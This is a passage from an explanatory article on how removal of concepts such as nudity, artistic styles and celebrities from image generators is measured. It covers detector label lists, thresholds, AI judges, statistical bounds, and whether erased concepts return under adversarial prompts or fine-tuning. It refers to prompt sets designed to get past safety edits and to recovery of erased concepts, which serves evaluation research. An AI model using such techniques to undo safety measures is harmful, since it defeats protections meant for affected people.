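If the labeller counts every round-eared mouse as Mickey, the average list is (1, 0) for Mickey and (−1, 0) for the others. LEACE sets the first number to zero in every picture's list. Both averages are then (0, 0), and the lists no longer show which mice had round ears. The information about gloves is unchanged.

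Suppose the labeller now counts only the gloved, round-eared mouse as Mickey, perhaps because the bare-handed version is in the public domain. The averages are (1, 1) for Mickey and (−⅓, −⅓) for the other three. To make them equal, LEACE subtracts the mean of each pair of numbers from both numbers in the pair, which gives the last column of the table. Both averages are again (0, 0), so the guarantee holds.

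An auditor who counts any mouse with round ears as Mickey can still find him. A linear classifier that answers "yes" whenever the first number is zero or more gets three of the four pictures right, when guessing would get two. The proof is correct, but it applies only to the labeller's definition of Mickey, which differs from the auditor's.

Careless labelling does less harm than a different definition. If labellers marked a tenth of the pictures wrongly at random, the two averages would move closer together, but the direction from one to the other would stay the same. With enough pictures, LEACE would still remove that direction. A definition that leaves out every bare-handed mouse changes the direction, and collecting more pictures under that definition would only give LEACE a more precise estimate of the wrong one.

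## Choosing a test for whether the concept is still there

Published work on image generators can also define a concept one way when erasing it and another way when testing for it. The mismatch is harder to notice there because the test's definition is built into a program. A paper may name its target as "nudity" and then count an image as a failure whenever a detector finds a bare armpit. Its results then treat bare armpits as nudity, whether or not its authors or readers would.

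In practice, choosing a test also means choosing a definition of the concept, and the main kinds of test imply quite different definitions.

| Test | When the concept counts as present |
|---|---|
| Body-part detector | A program finds a listed body part with enough confidence |
| Artist or object classifier | The target's name is the program's best guess, or one of its best guesses |
| Image-text similarity | There is no yes or no, only a score for how well the picture fits a phrase naming the target |
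| Comparison with the original model | The picture has changed too little from what the unedited model drew |
| Vision-language model | A model that reads both pictures and text answers a question or applies written instructions |
| Human vote | Most viewers think it is there |

### Nudity as a list of body parts

Most papers on erasing nudity use NudeNet, a free program that labels the body parts it finds in a picture and gives each label a confidence score between 0 and 1. The researchers decide which labels count as nudity. One common list has nine exposed parts: female breasts, female genitals, male genitals, the anus, buttocks, male breasts (a man's bare chest), bellies, feet and armpits. A picture of an otherwise dressed person with bare feet therefore counts as nudity.

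*ScaleErasure* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used these nine labels to compare erasure methods on Infinity, an image generator that starts with a tiny, coarse picture and adds detail as it enlarges it. The researchers gave Infinity 931 prompts from I2P, a collection of real users' prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, and counted the exposed body parts NudeNet found at a threshold of 0.6. The count was 1,042 for the unedited model and 646 after applying UCE, one of the methods from the "cat" test. This 38% drop looks like a modest success.

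An appendix to the paper gives the count for each label, so a reader can apply a narrower definition to the same pictures. If only buttocks, female breasts, genitals and the anus count as explicit, UCE made the model worse. The total rose from 303 (17 + 283 + 3 + 0) before the edit to 345 (19 + 303 + 22 + 1) afterwards, an increase of 14%.

Armpits account for 381 of the 396-detection fall in NudeNet's overall count, dropping from 485 before the edit to 104 after it. The other eight labels together fell only 3%, from 557 to 542. The rise in explicit detections doesn't depend on one debatable label either. It is 8% if men's chests are added to the explicit list, and still 14% if buttocks are removed from it.

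The next table makes the same comparison for several of the methods in the paper. SLD steers a model away from unsafe content during generation, and ESD-u is a version of ESD.

| Method | All nine labels | Change | Explicit labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 1,042 | | 303 | |
| SLD-medium | 744 | −29% | 201 | −34% |
| UCE | 646 | −38% | 345 | +14% |
| RECE | 549 | −47% | 278 | −8% |
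| ESD-u | 296 | −72% | 82 | −73% |
| ScaleErasure | 182 | −83% | 46 | −85% |

UCE and RECE both beat SLD-medium with nine labels but lose to it with the explicit labels. The two best methods stay in the same order with either list. The choice of labels seems to matter most for middling results, which are also the ones someone might be tempted to present as a success.

These are counts of body parts, and one picture can contain several, so the share of pictures with nudity may have changed by a different amount. Wang and colleagues also had to adapt UCE to a kind of generator it wasn't designed for. The figures are therefore poor evidence about UCE in general, but they show how much a verdict can depend on the list of labels used.

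### One detector, three thresholds

A NudeNet label counts only if its confidence score reaches the threshold. If NudeNet gives a picture of a woman in a low-cut dress a score of 0.5 for exposed breasts, the picture counts as nudity at a threshold of 0.45 but not at 0.6.

Papers from 2026 use at least three NudeNet thresholds. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, count a picture as nude if any of the nine parts scores above 0.45. Wang and colleagues use 0.6. Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, use 0.8 because they think NudeNet gives too many false positives at lower settings. Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, use 0.6 for most of their tests but 0.45 for MMA, a set of prompts that other researchers designed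 to get past safety measures. *TEA* takes the 0.45 threshold from an earlier paper.

Any choice of threshold biases the test. A low threshold flags more real nudity but also more low-cut dresses, so it makes every erasure method look worse. Raising it reduces both and makes every method look better.

The choice of threshold can have a large effect on published numbers. Two of the papers tested FLUX.1-dev, a widely used image generator, on a set of adversarial prompts called MMA before any erasure. *GEM* (Grebe, Braun and colleagues, 2026) used a threshold of 0.6 and found nudity in 27.4% of the pictures. Farashah and colleagues used 0.45 and found it in 67.9%. The threshold probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the papers' results also differ on two other sets of adversarial prompts, Ring-A-Bell and P4D, where both used 0.6. But those gaps are about 8 and 11 percentage points,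 compared with 40 for MMA.

This makes it unsafe to compare results across papers. After erasure, the figures for MMA were 1.7% in Grebe and colleagues' paper and 12.2% in the other. Much of that sevenfold gap could come from the measurements rather than the methods.

### Skin or sexual content?

Farashah and colleagues began to doubt their test. Their method had worked well on two versions of Stable Diffusion, but on FLUX, NudeNet still flagged 48.1% of the Ring-A-Bell pictures after erasure. When they looked at flagged pictures, they found people wearing clothes. NudeNet had flagged them for bare shoulders, midriffs and upper chests.

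They then tested the same pictures again with LlavaGuard, a vision-language model trained to judge whether an image is safe and, if not, which category of harm it belongs to. They counted only the pictures it flagged for nudity or sexually explicit content. The table gives the share of pictures that each program flagged.

| Prompts | NudeNet, unedited | LlavaGuard, unedited | NudeNet, after erasure | LlavaGuard, after erasure |
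|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | 67.9% | 11.5% | 12.2% | 0.3% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 72.2% | 46.8% | 48.1% | 16.5% |
| P4D | 58.7% | 20.7% | 13.2% | 0.8% |

NudeNet and LlavaGuard must have classified at least 56% of the unedited model's MMA pictures differently. For Ring-A-Bell, the erasure lowered NudeNet's figure by a third but LlavaGuard's by nearly two thirds.

Farashah and colleagues call the flagged pictures of clothed people false positives, which is right if nudity is defined as exposed genitals or breasts. But NudeNet also has a label for exposed bellies, so it can be accurate when it flags a bare midriff, and the mistake is then in counting that label as nudity. Farashah and colleagues also suggest that FLUX's sharper, more realistic skin may trigger the detector more often. If so, the same threshold is not equally strict for older and newer models.

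LlavaGuard's lower numbers may not be accurate, because the team turned to it after seeing a disappointing result and didn't have people label the pictures to find out how much real nudity it missed. Still, they ran it on both the unedited model and their own, which is fair, and the gap is too large to ignore. They kept NudeNet for their main results so that readers could compare them with earlier papers. That is reasonable for any one paper, but it also means that the whole field keeps defining nudity by a list of body parts from 2019.

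### Written instructions and the doubtful cases

A vision-language model can apply a definition written in ordinary language, which should bring the test closer to what a requester wrote. Kil and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, this way. For nudity, they instructed it to choose among four labels: "NotRelevant" for a picture with no human figure, "Safe" for a covered person, "Partial" for some exposure, and "Full" for clear and explicit nudity.

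Many labels depend on the details of those instructions. The "Partial" examples include swimsuits, lingerie and someone "topless but wearing bottoms", while the "Full" examples include "fully exposed breasts". A picture of a topless woman in jeans fits both. The model must choose the safer, lower label when a picture is ambiguous, so this one would probably count as "Partial". The paper's main measure, the safety rate, is the share of pictures labelled "Safe" or "Partial". An image generator that always drew topless women in jeans could therefore get a perfect score for erasing nudity. The TAKE IT DOWN Act's list of body parts, by contrast, includes the female nipple.

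The rule for judging doubtful cases can change a result even if the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose an edited model draws 1,000 pictures, of which 50 clearly contain the target, 100 are borderline and 850 are clean. The concept is reported absent from 95% of the pictures if the judge's instructions count borderline pictures as clean, and from 85% if they count them as containing the target. Few readers would think to check the instructions for this rule.

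The rule can also vary within a paper. For nudity, Kil and colleagues tell the judge to treat abstract or stylised figures as safe unless they are explicit, so most marble statues would pass. For violence, they say that a cartoon or painted style doesn't make a scene any less severe. Both choices are defensible, but a company that adopted all the instructions might not realise that it was allowing nudes in paintings but not battles.

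The paper compared the two tests by having NudeNet re-score pictures that Qwen had already judged, and the top-ranked method changed. The paper's own method, which steers parts of a picture towards safe alternatives during generation, had the highest safety rate on all four sets of nudity prompts when Qwen was the judge. A combination of two earlier methods, SAFREE and SGF, did best on all four under NudeNet. On P4DN, a set of 151 prompts, Qwen labelled 26% of that combination's pictures as full nudity and NudeNet flagged only 6%, so NudeNet passed at least 30 pictures that Qwen considered explicit.

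NudeNet was the stricter test in the FLUX comparison but the more lenient one here, at least for those pictures, so readers can't correct for the difference by assuming that it always overreports nudity. Kil and colleagues introduced the instructions and the winning method in the same paper. An independent team might have defined the "Partial" label differently, though that doesn't make the result wrong.

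### Styles, objects and characters

Tests for artistic style usually rely on a classifier that predicts the artist. Li and colleagues count Van Gogh's style as present if his name is among the classifier's top ten predictions, so a picture would count even if the classifier ranked Monet first and Van Gogh eighth.

This is a broad definition of a style, and it makes erasure harder. An edited model succeeds only if ten other artists seem more likely than Van Gogh. The same rule makes it easier to show that the edit left other styles intact, because Monet's style counts as preserved if his name is anywhere in the top ten. Counting only the best guess would narrow the target, and many of the pictures that failed the erasure test would pass. As with ArtSavant's classifier, the result also depends on which other artists are on the list.

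For churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench, the same paper uses a general object classifier and counts only its top prediction. That classifier also has a label for monasteries, so if an edited model draws a stone building with a bell tower and the top prediction is "monastery", the test counts the church as removed. The object test therefore treats doubtful cases as successful removals, while the style test treats them as failures.

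An unedited model can often pass these tests. Li and colleagues ran theirs on Stable Diffusion 3 before erasing anything, and it scored 32.5% for the "erasure" of Van Gogh, 47.5% for tench and 52.5% for nudity. One reason may be that they had chosen prompts that worked reliably on an older model, Stable Diffusion 1.4. RAZOR, an erasure method, scored 30.5% for Van Gogh, slightly below the unedited model. Without the unedited model's score, a reader might have taken RAZOR's result for a partial success.

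Farashah and colleagues test style differently, by measuring how much a picture changes. They give the original and edited models the same prompt and calculate LPIPS, a score for how different two pictures look. They count a larger change on Van Gogh prompts as stronger erasure, which defines his style as whatever the original model drew. The score would rise if the edited model replaced one convincing Van Gogh with another that had a different composition, or if it produced a blurred picture. To check for general damage, they also measure the change on prompts for other artists. With SAFREE on Stable Diffusion 3.5, the score was 0.41 for Van Gogh prompts and 0.49 for the others, so the method changed pictures in the styles it was meant to preserve more than it changed the Van Gogh pictures.

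For cartoon characters, Wang and colleagues use CLIP to measure how closely a picture fits a phrase naming the character. A lower score means the picture is less like the character. On Pikachu, UCE and their own method scored nearly the same, at 22.50 and 22.48. On SpongeBob, UCE scored 28.49 and their method 23.32, but these scores don't show how low a score must be before SpongeBob is gone. A score of 28 might come from a recognisable SpongeBob or from an ordinary yellow sponge. The main results also give no score for the unedited model as a baseline.

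Asking a model directly whether a picture shows the concept avoids that problem. Grebe and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that can read images, whether pictures showed particular celebrities and characters. They first tested Gemini on 100 pictures from the unedited image generator, and it recognised the intended subject more than 99% of the time. After they erased Albert Einstein from the generator, Gemini recognised him in 1 picture out of 100.

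That preliminary check is good practice, and more papers should include it. But it tests Gemini only on clear cases, because an unedited model asked for Einstein draws an obvious Einstein, which people and programs both recognise easily. If the erasure is incomplete, an edited model is more likely to draw an elderly man with a moustache and untidy white hair. Pictures like that are harder to judge, and nobody had tested Gemini on them.

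### Passing with a ruined picture

A detector that checks only for the target concept will pass a picture that contains nothing. Kil and colleagues show images that heavy steering had reduced to noise, which NudeNet classified as safe.

On the 79 prompts in their version of Ring-A-Bell, NudeNet detected nudity in only 9% of the pictures produced after applying the method RECE. Qwen found no full nudity, but it labelled 36 of the pictures (46%) "NotRelevant" because they didn't show a person. By Qwen's labels, RECE succeeded on every prompt if the target is "no nudity", but failed on nearly half if the request was for a model that draws people with their clothes on.

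SAeUron, another method in Li and colleagues' comparison, is a more extreme case. On Stable Diffusion 1.4 it scored 100% on all six targets, from nudity to tench. Li and colleagues also gave every edited model 200 ordinary captions and used CLIP to measure how well the pictures matched them. The original model averaged 25.75, while the models edited with SAeUron averaged about 14, apparently because they had stopped drawing most other things users asked for as well as the targets.

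Wang and colleagues found something similar when they removed the component of their method that limits the edit to the regions of a picture that seem relevant to nudity. The share of pictures in which NudeNet still found nudity fell from 10% to under 4%. But a standard measure of how far the model's ordinary pictures have drifted from a reference set rose from 2.9 to 73.1 (lower is better).

Tests for celebrities have a similar problem. The program that Farashah and colleagues used to recognise famous people has to find a face first, and a picture without one counts as a successful erasure. They therefore reported how often each method produced a face. ESD did so between 66% and 74% of the time for the erased celebrities, so at least a quarter of its apparent successes could have been pictures with no detectable face. Their own method produced a face about 97% of the time or more.

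Whether an image with no person in it counts as a failure depends on the request. Someone who wants her likeness removed from a model may not care if users get an empty room instead, but a developer who has promised customers a working image generator will. A single success rate hides whether the likeness remained or the person disappeared, so the remedy is to measure the two separately, as Farashah and colleagues do with faces.

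### Checking the tests against people

If the written definition refers to what people would recognise or find explicit, the obvious way to check a program is to compare it with people's judgements. Kil and colleagues recruited 20 volunteers to label 400 pictures covering eight kinds of harmful content, and kept the 328 that received at least three votes. They compared the majority's label for each picture with Qwen's.

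The two chose the same label, out of four, for 62% of the pictures. If "Safe" and "Partial" count as one label, as they do in the safety rate, agreement rises to 83%. Agreement was highest for sexual content, at 93%, and lowest for harassment, at 70%. This order isn't surprising, because nudity has visible features that an instruction can list, while harassment depends on how the people in a picture relate to each other.

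Across the eight categories, Qwen was a strict judge, even though its nudity instructions were to lean towards leniency when in doubt. It caught 32 of the 34 pictures that people considered full violations, but it gave that label to 85 pictures, so people agreed with only 38% of those labels. When it called a picture acceptable, people agreed 98% of the time.

These figures make Qwen a useful substitute for human voters, at least for sexual content, though only 43 of the pictures were in that category. They don't validate the definition itself, because the volunteers worked from a shortened version of Qwen's instructions. If most of them called a topless woman in jeans "Partial", they may have just been following those instructions. To find out whether the definition was sensible, the researchers would have had to ask people who hadn't seen the instructions, or whoever wanted nudity removed.

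In a smaller study, human ratings and automated measures gave opposite rankings of two erasure methods. Wang and colleagues had ten people compare 20 groups of pictures and rate each method from 1 to 5 on how well it had erased the target, for a maximum total of 1,000 points. SLD-medium scored 734 and ESD-u 701. But NudeNet detected two and a half times as many exposed body parts after SLD-medium as after ESD-u, and SLD-medium's pictures for Pikachu prompts were much closer to Pikachu than ESD-u's, as measured by CLIP.

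This may be partly because the 20 groups mixed nudity with characters, artistic styles and violence, and SLD-medium had suppressed violence better than ESD-u according to a separate classifier. The same people also rated SLD-medium's pictures as more natural. Viewers who see an undistorted picture beside a distorted one may also judge the undistorted one better at erasing the concept. So a human vote isn't automatically the best test, and it needs a precise question, ideally about one concept at a time.

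### Matching the test to the written definition

The surest way to choose a test is to start from the wording of the target's definition. If the definition lists body parts, a body-part detector is suitable, provided the engineer uses the same list. The NudeNet labels closest to the anatomical part of the TAKE IT DOWN Act are female breasts, genitals and the anus. With those labels, Wang and colleagues' count for UCE rises from 286 to 326. The match still isn't exact, because the Act refers to nipples and NudeNet to breasts, so someone has to decide whether a very low neckline counts.

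If a concept is defined by whether people recognize it, testing for it requires viewers or a program that reproduces their judgments. For Mickey Mouse, a vision-language model could replace a panel of viewers if it classified the 30 in-between mice as they did. Agreement on official Disney pictures would be very little evidence that the model could replace them.

No detector can test for consent. If the definition depends on it, an honest auditor would say so and test a visible substitute, such as whether the model undressed the person in an uploaded photograph.

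Grebe and colleagues recommend testing edited models on harmless cases close to the target. In their example, a model should still show a surfer at the beach in suitable clothing after an engineer has erased nudity. Such cases are just as useful for choosing the test. Before anyone edits the model, an auditor could collect 200 pictures near the boundary, including surfers, statues, breastfeeding mothers and lingerie advertisements, and have several people label them using the written definition. Suppose the labelers agree on 150 pictures, and one detector matches their answers on 140 of these while another matches on 105. The auditor should choose the first detector, and can try different thresholds and lists of labels on the same pictures.

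A developer who sees the results of several tests before choosing one can nearly always find a definition that makes the removal look successful, even if every reported figure is accurate. UCE's 38% reduction and its 14% increase, for example, are both correct. An auditor can remove most of this freedom by settling the labels, the threshold and the rule for doubtful pictures in advance, and by running the same test on the unedited model.

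The 50 pictures on which the labellers disagreed are also worth keeping, because they show which kinds of output the definition leaves open. The auditor can report those kinds separately. If an edited model produces 1,000 pictures, of which 20 clearly show the target and 30 are of a kind that divided the labellers, the fairest estimate of how often the target still appears is 2% to 5%. A requester who wants a narrower range has to improve the definition, since a better detector won't help.

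## How much a passed test proves

An edited model may still sometimes produce the target even if an auditor's detector finds no trace of it in the model's pictures. How often it could do so, given that result, depends on how many pictures the auditor checked, which prompts produced them and how many mistakes the detector makes.

In *VisualErase*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 to stop drawing nudity, then tested it with prompts designed to bring nudity back. In one test, the nudity detector NudeNet marked 36 of 118 cases as nude, while the researchers' own stricter rule marked none.

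The stricter rule counts a picture as nudity only if it recognisably shows female breasts or nipples, genitals, an anus or bare buttocks. It relies mainly on LlavaGuard, which must return a sufficiently confident yes to two questions, one about anatomy and one about the whole picture. The pictures that only NudeNet marked include clothed people, men's torsos, suits of armour and puppets. In others, the edited model had drawn a censor-style blur over part of the body, which the rule counts as a successful removal.

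The new, stricter rule helped the researchers' own method, VisualErase. Three rival methods did better than VisualErase on this test by NudeNet's count, but none did by the new rule. In the rule's favour, the program that applied it had no information about which model had made each picture, and the researchers used the same thresholds for every method.

### Zero hits in 118 cases

Assume for now that the stricter rule is always right. The model could still draw nudity occasionally, because 118 cases can easily miss a rare failure. If each case independently has a probability p of showing nudity, the probability of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

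(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 118 cases, the bound is 2.5%. If the true rate were higher, more than 95% of such tests would produce at least one nude picture.

A 2.5% limit is loose for a product with many users, because it would allow up to 2,500 nude pictures in 100,000 similar requests. To show that a model fails at most once in 10,000 requests, an auditor would need about 30,000 pictures without a hit.

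A large test with one failure can be better evidence than a small test with none. On another set of about 1,000 prompts, the rule marked one of VisualErase's pictures. With one hit in n prompts, the upper bound on the hit rate is about 4.7/n, which is 0.47% here. That is less than a fifth of the bound from the 118 clean cases.

### Allowing for missed cases

Xiang and colleagues checked the stricter rule on 83 labelled pictures, 19 of which showed nudity. It caught 15 of the 19, a sensitivity of 79%, and wrongly flagged none of the other 64. If the rule would flag up to 2.5% of cases, the true rate could therefore be as high as 2.5% ÷ 0.79, or about 3.2%.

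Nineteen pictures are too few to measure sensitivity well. A rule that caught only 58% of nude pictures would still catch at least 15 out of 19 about one time in twenty. With a sensitivity of 58%, the bound rises to 4.3%. This is still slightly too low, because it combines two limits that each have a 5% chance of being wrong. Reducing each chance to 2.5% gives a flagged rate of up to 3.1% and a sensitivity of at least 54%, which raises the bound to about 5.7%. More than half of this bound comes from uncertainty about the rule and the extra caution needed to combine the two limits.

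The true sensitivity may be lower still. The researchers chose the rule's thresholds using the same 83 pictures, which tends to make a rule look better than it is. They also call the labels "determinate", so they apparently left out the pictures that were hardest to classify.

### Where the cases came from

The 3/n bound applies only to the population that the cases represent, and only if the auditor drew them independently. The 118 cases come from a benchmark meant to make erased models fail. They aren't a random sample of what people ask for, so the bound is weak evidence about ordinary use, where the failure rate is probably much lower. It also doesn't cover kinds of prompt that the benchmark leaves out.

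Xiang and colleagues don't explain how they arrived at 118 cases. Their percentages for VisualErase and the unedited model fit that total, but those for most of the rival methods fit 142 instead. *Empty SPACE* (2026), another paper on concept erasure, describes a set of 142 nudity-related prompts from I2P. If the 118 come from that set, readers would need to know why the other 24 are missing before comparing the methods.

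Similar prompts also provide less evidence than the same number of independent prompts. If the 118 cases were 59 pairs of near-duplicates, and both prompts in a pair always gave the same result, n would be 59 and the first bound would double to 5%.

For these reasons, the 2.5% figure is best read as a bound for further cases chosen in the same way, but no one can say how the original cases were chosen. A developer that wants a bound for ordinary use could draw prompts at random from its users' requests. It would also need a separate test of deliberate attempts to get around the erasure, and the two results shouldn't be averaged.

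### Correcting the flagged rate

When a detector does flag some pictures, the auditor has to allow for false alarms as well as missed cases. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this in 1978, for surveys of disease. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it from the two ways in which a case can test positive:

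flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.96 flags 5% of an edited model's pictures. The share that actually contain the target is then 0.01 ÷ 0.76, or about 13 in 1,000. The detector correctly flags 10 or 11 of those 13 and wrongly flags about 39 of the other 987, so roughly four out of five flags are false alarms.

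This correction can make a removal look much more successful, but the result depends heavily on the specificity. If the specificity were 0.98, the true rate would be 3.8%, and at 0.95 it would be zero. At 0.94 the formula gives −1.4%, which is impossible. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, note that the method often produces negative rates. They object more strongly to treating sensitivity and specificity as known, because researchers always estimate them from data.

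Measuring a false-alarm rate to within a percentage point takes many clean pictures. The rule in *VisualErase* raised no false alarms on 64 clean pictures, but by the same reasoning as before, its false-alarm rate could be as high as 4.6%.

Edwards and colleagues show how much this matters with a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, in which a rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 women (5.3%). The correction reduced this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the survey was compatible with anything from no infections to a rate of nearly 10%. Most of that uncertainty arose because the test's specificity was estimated from only 32 uninfected people.

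*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same correction to AI models that grade other models' outputs, and adds confidence intervals. But an auditor can't safely measure a judge's accuracy on one model's outputs and reuse the figures for another's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade two language models' answers to biology questions. The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Dividing by such a small number magnifies any error, and in one of Fiedler's comparisons the corrected result favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

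The same problem probably affects concept erasure, because an edited model tends to produce less obvious versions of the target than the original did. Suppose the detector's sensitivity is 0.80 on the original model's pictures but only 0.40 on the edited model's. With the same specificity and the same 5% flagged, the true rate is 2.8%, about twice what an auditor would get by reusing the old sensitivity.

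### When there is no right answer

The Rogan-Gladen correction assumes that every case has a right answer. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* defines sensitivity for samples "known with certainty to be disease positive". A woman either has HIV or doesn't, even before a test shows which. But a better test can't settle whether a borderline image, such as one of a transparent bikini, counts as nudity.

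An auditor who uses the correction anyway has to count the borderline pictures as either nude or clean. Suppose a validation set has 100 clearly nude pictures, 100 borderline ones and 800 clean ones. The detector flags 90 of the nude pictures, 50 of the borderline ones and 8 of the clean ones. It then flags 10% of an edited model's pictures.

| Definition | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate for the edited model |
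|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: borderline pictures are clean | 90% | 93.6% | 4% |
| Broad: borderline pictures are nude | 70% | 99% | 13% |

The detector made the same decisions in both rows, so the corrected rate triples only because the auditor relabelled 100 pictures that people disagree about. The auditor should therefore report a range of 4% to 13%, depending on the definition. But that range assumes that the edited model produces the same mix of borderline and clean pictures as the validation set, which erasure is likely to change.

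*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) recommends intervals of this kind for language models. In one example, the task is to decide whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American might take it as an affectionate name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team, while a Dutch reader might recognise a wartime insult. Both answers are reasonable, so treating the majority vote as correct hides a real disagreement. The paper suggests estimating how many items have more than one reasonable answer, then using that estimate to calculate the highest and lowest possible scores. The interval is much narrower if the evaluator also knows which items those are.

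The way an auditor asks raters a question can also hide disagreement. In most rating tasks, people must choose a single answer even if they think two are reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) instead lets raters select every answer they find reasonable. Across 11 rating tasks, with 9 commercial AI models as candidate judges, the single-answer method sometimes selected a judge that performed as much as 31% worse than the one selected by the multiple-answer method. In simulations in an earlier version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, single answers also made a property such as toxicity seem rarer than it was.

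An auditor of an erased model could easily use this method. Labellers would mark each picture "nude", "not nude" or both. The narrow count would include only the pictures that most labellers mark as "nude" alone. The broad count would include every picture that most labellers mark as "nude", whether or not they also mark it "not nude".

Agreement among labellers isn't enough to make a measurement valid, though. Guerdan and colleagues (2024) describe a hypothetical guideline that calls a comment derogatory whenever it contains a word from a fixed list. Every comment then has one right answer, but the results are misleading if the list is bad. Likewise, if a nudity test counts bare armpits, knowing its exact sensitivity and specificity makes the measured rate more accurate, but that rate still includes images that show only bare armpits.

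### Reporting a range

A range should cover disagreement about the definition but not obvious detector errors. For VisualErase, an auditor could report 0 to 36 hits in 118 cases, or 0% to 31%, but that range would treat puppets and suits of armour as borderline nudity. Someone has to check the 36 cases first to remove such errors. If reviewers agreed that 26 were clean and disagreed about 10, mostly blurred bodies (an invented split), the range would be 0% to 8%, and sampling error could raise its upper end to about 14%.

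Sometimes a method's results vary so little between definitions that the choice of definition hardly matters. In Wang and colleagues' tests, ScaleErasure cut detections by more than 80% with either list of labels. UCE's result depended on the list, so a single figure for UCE would be misleading.

A developer might reasonably argue that, for some targets, fuzzy edges don't matter once the clear cases are gone. If a model no longer draws Pikachu but occasionally produces a vaguely similar yellow rodent, the character's owner has lost little. Explicit pictures usually do more harm than borderline ones, so removing them is worthwhile even if people never agree about the rest.

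Erasure can turn clear cases into borderline ones. Suppose 1,000 prompts for the target produce 900 clear cases, 50 borderline ones and 50 clean ones before the edit, and no clear cases, 400 borderline ones and 600 clean ones after it. If only clear cases count, the rate has fallen from 90% to zero. If borderline cases count too, it has fallen from 95% to 40%. A test that counts only clear cases can't distinguish this model from one that draws nothing like the target.

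Borderline pictures also matter more for some requests than for others. An illustrator can lose work to pictures that a client finds close enough to hers, even if critics would argue about the resemblance. When the request concerns a person's likeness, it matters who judges the pictures. After Xiang and colleagues erased Taylor Swift from the model, a face-recognition program still identified her in eight pictures across three tests. The researchers looked at the eight, found nothing recognisable as Swift, and attributed the matches to an error by the program, though they left its figures in their results. They may well be right, but they were judging their own model, and they don't report asking anyone else. A panel of people who know her face well would have been more convincing.

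### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

Even a perfect detector, applied to a large random sample of a model's outputs, measures only what the model generates. Someone who wants a concept removed rather than suppressed also needs to know whether the model still contains it.

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways erasure could work. With avoidance, the prompt no longer leads the model to the concept, but the model keeps most of what it needs to draw it. With destruction, the model itself becomes very unlikely to draw the concept, so a prompt for it produces the nearest thing the model can still draw.

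It is hard to tell from ordinary outputs whether a concept has been removed from a model or can still be recovered. Lu and colleagues applied seven erasure methods to ten kinds of object and three artistic styles. With normal prompts, a classifier recognised the target in at most 4.4% of pictures on average for every method. But unusual inputs can bring an erased concept back. In one such test, the recognition rate reached 71% for UCE but only 6% for STEREO, a method that trains against attempts at recovery.

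The more thorough methods did more damage to the rest of the model. The classifier recognised unrelated concepts in 53% of pictures after STEREO, compared with 75% after UCE. A developer who cares only about ordinary users might therefore reasonably choose UCE, but someone who objects to the model containing the concept at all would have reason to reject UCE.

Lu and colleagues also gradually increased the strength of each edit and tracked what the model drew instead of the target. With methods that seemed to destroy a concept, the model often converged on one substitute, while ESD's substitutes varied more. They warn that this evidence isn't conclusive, because a model that merely avoids a concept can also converge on one.

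If a test brings the concept back, the model must have retained something about it. But passing every known test doesn't prove the concept is gone, since the model may fail a test invented later. The 3/n bound doesn't apply here, because nobody can draw a random sample from all the possible ways of looking for a concept.

### What later training can undo

A model can also change after it passes. People who download an image generator often fine-tune it (train it a little further), for example to draw their own pet. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested whether such training would undo an erasure. They erased guns or nudity from models, then trained those models on four pictures of a dog.

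The table shows how often prompts for the erased concept still produced it, before and after one common type of fine-tuning.

| Method | Guns, before | Guns, after | Nudity, before | Nudity, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% | 24% | 44% | 50% |
| UCE | 8% | 10% | 28% | 54% |
| Co-Erasing | 0% | 14% | 2% | 30% |
| ResAlign | 4% | 8% | 12% | 14% |

Co-Erasing had the best initial results in the table but lost much of its effect after fine-tuning. ResAlign, which was designed to survive fine-tuning, changed much less. The gun percentages are all multiples of two, which suggests about 50 prompts. If so, ResAlign's rise from 4% to 8% is only two extra pictures and could easily be chance. ESD's rise from 2% to 24% is too large to be chance.

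Li and colleagues noticed that fine-tuning leaves some parts of a model almost unchanged, and that in an erased model these parts stay close to their original state. Their method, SHACE, therefore makes its edits elsewhere. After the dog training, the rate for guns rose from 0% to 6% with this protection and to 34% without it. Both versions had scored perfectly on the first test, so an auditor who saw only that score couldn't have known which one would hold up better under further training.

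Li and colleagues acknowledge that neither SHACE nor similar methods can guarantee that a concept stays erased if someone deliberately retrains the model on it. A test result therefore applies only to the version the auditor tested. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can repeat the test after every update, but once it has released the parameters for download, it can't even find out how many altered versions exist.

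## Writing removal into an order, a law or a policy

A judge can punish a company for disobeying a court order, so the company must be able to tell in advance what the order forbids. That is easy when the order names a file and much harder when it names a style. Courts, legislators and companies have mostly replaced the concept with something easier to check, such as a list of songs, the results of ordinary prompts or an exact copy of a video.

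### What an American injunction must contain

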